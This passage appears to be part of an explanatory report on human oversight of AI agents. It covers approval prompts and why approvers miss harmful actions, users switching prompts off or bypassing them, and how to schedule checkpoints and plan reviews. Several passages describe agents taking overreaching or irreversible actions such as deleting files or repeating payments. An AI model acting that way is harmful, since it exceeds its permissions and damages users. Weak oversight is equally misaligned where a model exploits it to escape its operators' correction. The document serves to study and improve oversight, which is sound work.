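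A third group set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data before the day began. These participants saw 10.9 prompts on average but blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that answered every prompt. Yan cannot say which feature caused this, because the conditions differed in several ways. Still, the comparison shows that two designs can produce nearly the same number of prompts but quite different catch rates.

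### Do approvers get tired?

The catch rate can fall for at least three reasons: approvers get tired, they start to require stronger evidence before rejecting a request because nearly every request is safe, or they turn the prompts off. Each cause would produce a different relationship between the number of requests and s.

Research on tiredness began with British radar operators in the Second World War, who missed more submarines the longer they watched. The psychologist Norman Mackworth recreated the problem in the laboratory. His observers' detections fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly over the rest of a two-hour watch, according to the review *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Later experiments typically found that this decline, called the vigilance decrement, is complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. It is larger when events arrive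 quickly, even if the same share of them are targets.

*Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) calls the decline in performance with time on task one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but describes its cause as a central open question. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces a long dispute over whether people lose sensitivity (d′), the ability to tell signals from noise, or raise their criterion (c), the evidence they need before reporting a signal. Reviews in the 1970s found that a higher criterion explained most of the decline, but a 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies found that sensitivity fell by an average of 0.71 on a standardised scale, across many kinds of task. Klein and Feltmate caution that false alarms are so rare in many of these experiments that d′ is hard to estimate. People may also look away or daydream for part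 of the session, making neither catches nor false alarms, so the data look as if both d′ and c had changed.

*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) found that specialists' cancer detection rate did not change over 200 consecutive cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. The study analysed mammograms from more than a million women in England, which 360 specialists had read at work. Fewer than 1% of the women had cancer found at screening, so cancers were about as rare as harmful actions in the running example. The specialists also got faster, from an average of 74 seconds per case to 55.

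Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference from laboratory results. A mammogram stays on the screen until the specialist decides, whereas a radar signal vanishes. The specialists also chose their own pace and breaks and had a strong motive to find cancer. Evidence from other hospitals is less reassuring. In a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, cancer detections fell by 5% over the first 100 cases. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI* found that readers of breast MRI scans tended to become less accurate beyond 50 scans in one batch. It also cites a study of 2.9 million mammogram readings, which found small losses of sensitivity later in a batch and suggested batches of 60 to 70.

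With a 5% decline like the Norwegian one, an action meets the single-action condition, and is worth asking about, if it is at least 5% as risky as the requests that follow it. That threshold rises to 71% with the testers' decline and 80% with the full fall in Turan's curve. A guard should therefore ask about far fewer actions if approvers resemble Anthropic's testers than if they resemble radiologists.

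An approval prompt, like a mammogram, stays there until someone responds, but approvers are usually busy with another task and want the agent to continue. The testers' drop from 17% to 5% is also a relative decline of about 70%, much larger than the 10% in Mackworth's first half hour. The kind of tiredness those experiments measured is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop.

### A higher criterion

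The English specialists did recall fewer women for further tests as a session went on, from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% at the 200th case, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think that the specialists became less willing to report cancer but were no worse at recognising it. They recalled so many women at first that they could drop the weakest recalls and lose almost no detections. The Norwegian radiologists may have made the same shift from a stricter starting point, as their false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases, along with the 5% fall in detections.

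Approvers may raise their criterion because they learn that almost every request is safe. *Vigilance and Target Detection* offers this as a possible reason why observers become more conservative during a watch. It would be a gradual form of the prevalence effect. When targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Motivation may also contribute, since *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites an argument that much of the decline in vigilance is a strategic change driven by effort and motivation.

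If this is the cause, the mix of requests matters more than their number. The harmful share of a session's requests is q × H/e. In the 200-action example, it is 0.5% when the guard sends every action for approval and 3.5% when it sends only the best 20. Adding safe requests lowers this share, and so lowers s, even if the approver is alert. But once an approver has adjusted to the mix, more requests with the same mix should not reduce the catch rate further. A higher criterion also reduces needless refusals, so part of the change may be the right response to rare harm.

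Yan's results are weak evidence against this explanation. Seven of the 10 prompts in the guarded group concerned overreaching actions, compared with seven of 18 in the other group, yet the guarded group was no more inclined to refuse. But with so few prompts and no feedback, participants may not have learned how common overreach was.

As Skinner and Giesbrecht point out in *Beyond detection rate* (2025), a falling detection rate alone cannot separate a higher criterion from lost sensitivity.

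### Switched-off prompts

Many users turn off some or all of the requests. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% have rules for programs such as Python that can run almost anything. About 62% of users have used the mode that bypasses prompts or have clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode.

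These figures overlap, and they do not prove that people turned prompts off because there were too many. Some users may never have wanted prompts. But in the reports of damaged files described earlier, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* says the users who turned prompts off would otherwise have faced hundreds in a session. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* adds that permissions tend only to expand. Of the 21 agent systems it surveyed, 15 use runtime approval and 16 let users configure what the agent may do.

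If a share u of sessions still has prompts on, the approvers stop u × H × s of all harmful actions. With a quarter of sessions in bypass mode, full escalation in the 200-action example would stop 6.0% of the harm instead of 8.0%. Disabled prompts also limit what the proof about random guards covers. If a user clicks "don't ask again" at the 60th request, asking about everything is still best within that session, because the earlier catches still count. But the "don't ask again" rule persists, and the proof does not include the catches lost in later sessions. Asking too often can therefore make later sessions less safe, even if nobody is tired.

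People can still supervise an agent after switching off its approval prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic measurements suggesting that experienced users auto-approve actions more often but also interrupt the agent more often. However, an interruption may come too late to stop a fast, irreversible action.

### Breaks, fewer requests and planted tests

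The three causes respond differently to the remedies that operators usually consider.

| Cause | Breaks | Fewer requests | Planted test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | Restore some or all of the lost detection | Help by reducing load | Show when detection falls, and feedback may slow the fall |
| Higher criterion | Partly reset it, so false rejects rise too | Help if the guard removes mostly safe requests | Can lower it by making harm more common |
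| Prompts switched off | No effect | May prevent it, but leave existing rules in place | Show which actions run without review |

Laboratory experiments provide good evidence that breaks help. Mackworth found that a half-hour rest, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to pay attention had no effect. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. But breaks did not help the English specialists find more cancers. After a break of 20 minutes or more, their recall rate returned to about 4.7%, close to the 5% at the start of a working day, and then fell as before. Most of the extra recalls were false alarms. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that such specialists should choose their own breaks, citing an airport study in which screeners who could work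 for up to an hour detected as many simulated threats as those limited to 20 minutes.

Reducing the number of requests helps with all three causes only if the guard removes the right ones. Removing requests at random reduces the reviewer's load, but the mix of risky and safe requests stays the same and fewer actions are reviewed. Existing permissions have to be handled separately, because a user who has already allowed every Python command won't see the better-chosen prompts for those commands. Claude Code ignores rules broad enough to allow any code to run while its automated review is on, and restores them when the user turns it off.

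Planted test cases are requests that look harmful but cannot do damage, mixed in with the real ones. Airports have long used this method, projecting stored images of weapons or bombs onto X-rays of real bags to improve detection and identify officers who miss too many. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) notes that many countries require it, but that some of the images look unrealistic, which could reduce the benefit. Planted requests at an approval gate could also become less useful if approvers learn to recognise them.

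In a 200-action session with one real harmful action, adding ten planted ones raises the harmful share of requests from 0.5% to about 5%. The planted cases also add to the approver's load. Under the testers' catch rates, spreading them evenly over the session would lower the share of harm stopped from 8.0% by about 0.1 percentage points, so even a slight improvement in the approver's catch rate would make up for the added load. Any improvement may last after the tests end, because *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people who had trained with frequent signals later did better even when signals were rare.

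Mitchell and colleagues propose that a missed test case should trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They warn that the same records could be used for workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to satisfy the measure. One miss is also weak evidence about an individual approver. Even with 25 test cases, an approver whose true miss rate is 20% could easily score anywhere from 4% to 36%. However, placing test cases at random positions and pooling the results from many approvers would show how the catch rate changes with load. The refusal rate for safe requests at the same positions would show whether sensitivity or the criterion had changed. An operator could then replace Turan's assumed curve with a measured one.

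## Where in a long task should approvals be placed?

An operator who knows how many requests an approver can handle must still decide when the agent should make them. The approver can judge each action before it runs, approve a plan before the agent starts, check the work at intervals, or review the finished result. Later, less frequent reviews take less of the approver's time, but the agent may do something irreversible before a review happens.

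### What each placement can still prevent

| When the person decides | Irreversible errors they can still stop | Irreversible errors they see too late or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Before each action | Any harmful action they recognise | Only those they miss |
| Before the run, on a plan | Harmful steps that the plan states | Wrong details and unplanned steps during the run |
| At intervals | Those that would come after the checkpoint | Those since the previous checkpoint |
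| At the end | Harm from using or releasing the result | Everything the agent did during the run |

At a checkpoint partway through a run, the approver can block the next action but can only review earlier ones after they have run. If the agent in the running example pauses after every ten actions, each of its five harmful actions runs before the approver sees it, unless the approver stops the run at an earlier check. The approver can still undo reversible actions and keep one error from causing others.

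Review at the end of a task can prevent harm if the agent takes no irreversible step before then. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that write bug reports for engineers but cannot change the live system. The engineer therefore reviews the report before the only step that could do damage, which is changing that system.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state is a limited safeguard. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Restoration also leaves changes to outside systems in place, and the agent may repeat a payment it has already made.

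Users seem to prefer review at the start or end of a run. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) examines posts by users of the OpenClaw agent, who objected to approval requests for steps they had already approved and to requests sent where they could not answer them. One user ran the agent on a machine without a display, so the approval dialogs never appeared. But these complaints are about convenience and don't show where people catch the most errors.

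### Confirm, diagnose, correct and redo

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculate where checkpoints should go to save the most time. They first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks, such as booking travel and editing an image. Most people followed the same cycle:

- Confirm: compare the result with what they wanted.
- Diagnose: if it looks wrong, go through the steps in order until they find the first error.
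- Correct: tell the agent how to fix that step.
- Redo: wait while the agent repeats the work from that step onwards.

In the model, a run has N steps. If everything so far is correct, step i succeeds with probability p_i. After an error, every later state is incorrect until someone repairs the error. After each step, the scheduler either lets the agent continue or asks the person to verify the work, without knowing whether the current state is correct. If the person finds it correct, the run continues from there. If not, they search forward from the last verified step and find the first error, at step m. The run then resumes with m − 1 verified steps.

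Let V(i) be the lowest expected time still needed once the person has verified the first i steps. Let P be the probability that steps i + 1 to j all succeed, and Q(m) the probability that the first error comes at step m. If the next check comes after step j, the expected time is

T(i, j) = t_confirm + P·V(j) + Σ Q(m) × [(m − i)·t_diagnose + t_correct + (j − m + 1)·t_redo + V(m − 1)],

where the sum covers every m from i + 1 to j. The person always spends t_confirm. If the work is correct, V(j) remains. If step m is wrong, the person examines m − i steps and corrects one, the agent repeats j − m + 1, and V(m − 1) remains. Zhou and colleagues also let each of these times vary from step to step. The equation leaves out the agent's first attempt at each step, which every schedule needs.

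V(i) is the smallest T(i, j) over all possible next checks, and V(N) = 0 because nothing remains after the last verified step. The scheduler can therefore work backwards from the end of the task, calculating V(N − 1), then V(N − 2), and so on.

### A five-step example

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method with success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, diagnosing and redoing a step each take one unit of time. Correction time does not affect which schedule is best, because every schedule needs the same number of corrections on average.

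With four steps verified, only the last remains. The check takes one unit. With probability 0.15 the step is wrong, which adds two units and returns the run to the same point:

V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + V(4)), so V(4) = 1.53.

With three steps verified, the next check can come after step 4 or step 5. The equation gives 2.60 + 0.15·V(3) for step 4 and 2.03 + 0.15·V(3) for step 5, so it is better to wait, and V(3) = 2.39. Continuing backwards gives the full schedule:

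| Steps verified so far | Best next check | Expected time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | After step 5 | 1.53 |
| 3 | After step 5 | 2.39 |
| 2 | After step 5 | 3.22 |
| 1 | After step 3 | 5.48 |
| 0 | After step 2 | 7.51 |

If nothing goes wrong, the best schedule has the person check after step 2, when the two least reliable steps are done, and again after step 5. If the first error is in step 2, the run resumes with one verified step and the next check comes after step 3. By the same equation, checking after every step would take 8.96 units, and checking only at the end would take 9.68.

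### How long should the interval be?

When all steps are alike, the model leads to a simple approximation, derived here rather than by Zhou and colleagues. Let ε be the error rate per step, C the cost of a confirmation and n the number of steps between confirmations. The average confirmation cost per step is then C/n.

An interval contains an error with a probability of about nε. On average the error lies halfway through, so the person examines about n/2 steps and the agent repeats about n/2. Let R, the rework cost per step, be the average of the diagnosis and redo costs for one step. Each error then costs about nR, and the total cost per step is

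C/n + εRn.

This is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

n ≈ √(C/(εR)).

With C = R = 1 and a 1% error rate, the best interval is ten steps. If the error rate is a hundred times lower, the best interval is only ten times longer. For a very long run, the full equation also gives ten steps at 1%. At 10%, it gives three steps, while the approximation gives 3.2.

The approximation holds when errors are rare enough that few intervals contain one, and when the run is much longer than the interval. It also assumes that the person recognises every error and that the agent can redo any step. C should include only the fixed part of the confirmation time, such as the time the person takes to switch attention to the agent. Any part that grows in proportion to the number of steps adds the same time per step whatever the length of the interval.

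### The experiment with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule on 48 people from a university community, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps, with assumed success rates of 87.5% to 93% per step. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with the schedule's checkpoints and once with a single confirmation at the end.

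Intermediate checks cut the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them. Participants spent more time on confirmations in total, but 17% less on diagnosis and 22% less on redoing the work. Intermediate checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Early checks may be especially useful for real agents, since the original fault in Wang and colleagues' failed runs typically came in the first fifth of the run.

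The average saving in ordinary use would probably be smaller. Every run in the time comparison contained an error, but at the assumed success rates about a third of runs would have none, and extra checks only add time to those. The participants also compared the schedule only with confirmation at the end. Zhou and colleagues tested other schedules in simulation, where their schedule was slightly faster than the best one with randomly placed checks.

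### When the person checking misses the error

In the model, a person who checks an incorrect state always recognises it. Zhou and colleagues' first study had eight participants, who failed to identify an existing error in 5 of the 40 trials. Two of these were hotel bookings in which it was debatable whether the agent's choice was wrong. In the other three, from the cooking game, people noticed the unexpected result but did not find the first error, and they said they had expected the agent to correct itself. The 12.5% miss rate is rough, and too low if some of the 40 trials contained no error.

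*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found far more misses when people reviewed finished work. Twelve employees of a technology firm judged answers that an agent had found on the web, and caught between 39% and 65% of the wrong ones, depending on how the display summarised the agent's work. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

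The researchers then tested an improved display on twelve other people. It listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. People who found an error took 230 seconds on average, down from 271 with the ordinary display. But the published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display, a miss rate of 46%. Their average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer was 4.8 out of 7 with the improved display, up from 3.6 with the ordinary one.

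A miss at a checkpoint leaves an error in place and can also misdirect later repairs. In the five-step example, the work has a 51% chance of being wrong at the first check. An approver with m = 12.5% would certify incorrect work 6% of the time at that check, and one with m = 46% would do so 23% of the time. The scheduler then treats steps 1 and 2 as correct. If the person notices a problem after step 5, in the model they search only steps 3 to 5, so they may repair a later symptom and leave the original error.

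The interval formula can include misses if each later check gives the person a new, independent chance of noticing the error. An error then survives m/(1 − m) further intervals on average, and about

n/2 + n·m/(1 − m)

steps go wrong before anyone notices. If the person must then search and redo that whole stretch, R grows by a factor of (1 + m)/(1 − m) and the best interval shrinks. The table uses C = R = 1 and a 1% error rate. The last two columns give the share of original errors that nobody has noticed by the end of a 100-step run.

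| Miss rate at each check (m) | Steps affected per error, checking every 10 steps | Best interval | Unnoticed, checking every 10 steps | Unnoticed, one check at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 12.5% | 6 | 9 | 1.4% | 12.5% |
| 46% | 14 | 6 | 8.5% | 46% |
| 86% | 66 | 3 | 48% | 86% |

The independence assumption makes repeated checks look very effective here. If an approver who accepts a mistaken price once always accepts it again, checking every ten steps leaves as many errors unnoticed as one check at the end. More frequent checks may also raise m by making the approver less careful.

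### Saving time does not limit harm

Zhou and colleagues' equation minimises time, so it would give equal weight to a deleted database and a badly cropped photograph if "redoing" them took equally long.

If every check comes after the steps it covers, an irreversible error has already caused its loss L by the time of the check. L therefore adds the same expected amount per step at every checking interval, so the best interval stays the same however large L is. Shorter intervals reduce irreversible harm only when one error would lead to further harmful actions that a check could stop. Otherwise, the check has to come before the action to prevent the harm.

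Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy. An operator could use the paper's schedule for reversible work and add a separate gate before each irreversible action in the escalation band.

### Approving plans instead of actions

Plan approval comes before any action and needs only one decision. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may scrutinise plans more, as Anthropic says, but the two rates do not show that people detect more errors in plans.

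A refusal rate, like an approval rate, depends partly on how many proposals are bad and how many good ones people refuse. Someone who refused 39% of plans at random would match the reported figure without being able to tell good plans from bad.

A plan also combines many actions. If a person has a 3% chance of refusing each action, independently of the others, the chance of refusing at least one of 16 is 1 − 0.97^16, or 39%. A plan covering 16 actions could therefore produce the reported rate even if people examined each action no more carefully than they would a single request.

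*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) suggests that people may not be good at spotting flawed plans. Its 248 participants worked with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying credit card bills. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could intervene while the agent carried it out, some could do both and some could do neither. Three of the six plans were flawed, and most participants trusted them. Scores for how well trust matched a plan's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.03 to 0.27 for flawed plans and 0.75 to 0.97 for sound ones.

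Editing helped with one flawed plan, in which a single step contained two actions and the agent carried out only one. It raised the share of participants who got a correct result on that task from zero to 10–13%. But on average, participants' edits made all three sound plans worse.

Of 717 tasks with a high-quality plan, 235 (33%) still ended wrongly. In about half of those, the agent chose the right action but gave it the wrong details. In nearly all the rest, it failed to produce a valid action at some step. In one task, the plan was correct, but the agent often picked an itinerary that did not match the request. On that task, 3–6% of participants got the right result when the agent ran automatically, compared with 22–23% when they could intervene. Approving the plan could not have prevented the agent from picking the wrong itinerary, but a gate before the booking could have.

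### What deployed systems do

Most deployed agents in Pan and colleagues' survey worked in short stretches. Of 60 systems in production or pilot use whose developers answered the question, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five. In interviews, developers said they deliberately limited autonomy to keep their systems reliable.

Ten steps is also the best interval in the example with unit costs and a 1% error rate, but this isn't evidence that the developers chose well, because the survey doesn't report each system's error rate or review costs. "Intervention" can also mean something other than approval. The researchers recruited largely through their own networks and events. They collected the answers between July and October 2025, so agents may run for longer now.

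Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, offer a way to measure how much review a system needs. READY, their evaluation framework, starts with a reliability target and looks for the cheapest review policy that meets it. In their test, 16 AI systems answered 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system finished its work and stated its confidence. A person would then review the answers below a confidence threshold, so that

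reliability = (share accepted automatically × their accuracy) + (share reviewed × reviewer's success rate).

The researchers chose each threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A policy passed only if the lower end of its confidence range reached the 76% target.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy without review, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To pass, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%, mainly because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Some systems state only a handful of different confidence values, which leaves few thresholds to choose from and can explain part of such a gap. Two other systems with equal accuracy needed review of 61.9% and 33.9% of cases, even though the one that needed more review had the more informative confidence scores.

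Chatrath and colleagues assumed, but did not measure, that reviewers resolve 90% of cases correctly. They report that GPT-5.4's policy would fail if that rate fell below 80.5%, and Sonnet 5's if it fell below 67.7%. If reviewers were right 75% of the time, Sonnet 5's policy would still pass but GPT-5.4's would not.

READY's test is suited to review at the end of a task because the agent only answers questions about past records. The researchers could try many thresholds on the same saved answers, since reviewing an answer didn't change how the agent had produced it. A gate inside a run changes what the agent does next, so the researchers say an operator would have to run or simulate the agent under each policy. READY's target counts every wrong answer equally, but READY also allows a separate limit on severe losses, which an operator would need wherever a few failures could cause most of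 the harm.
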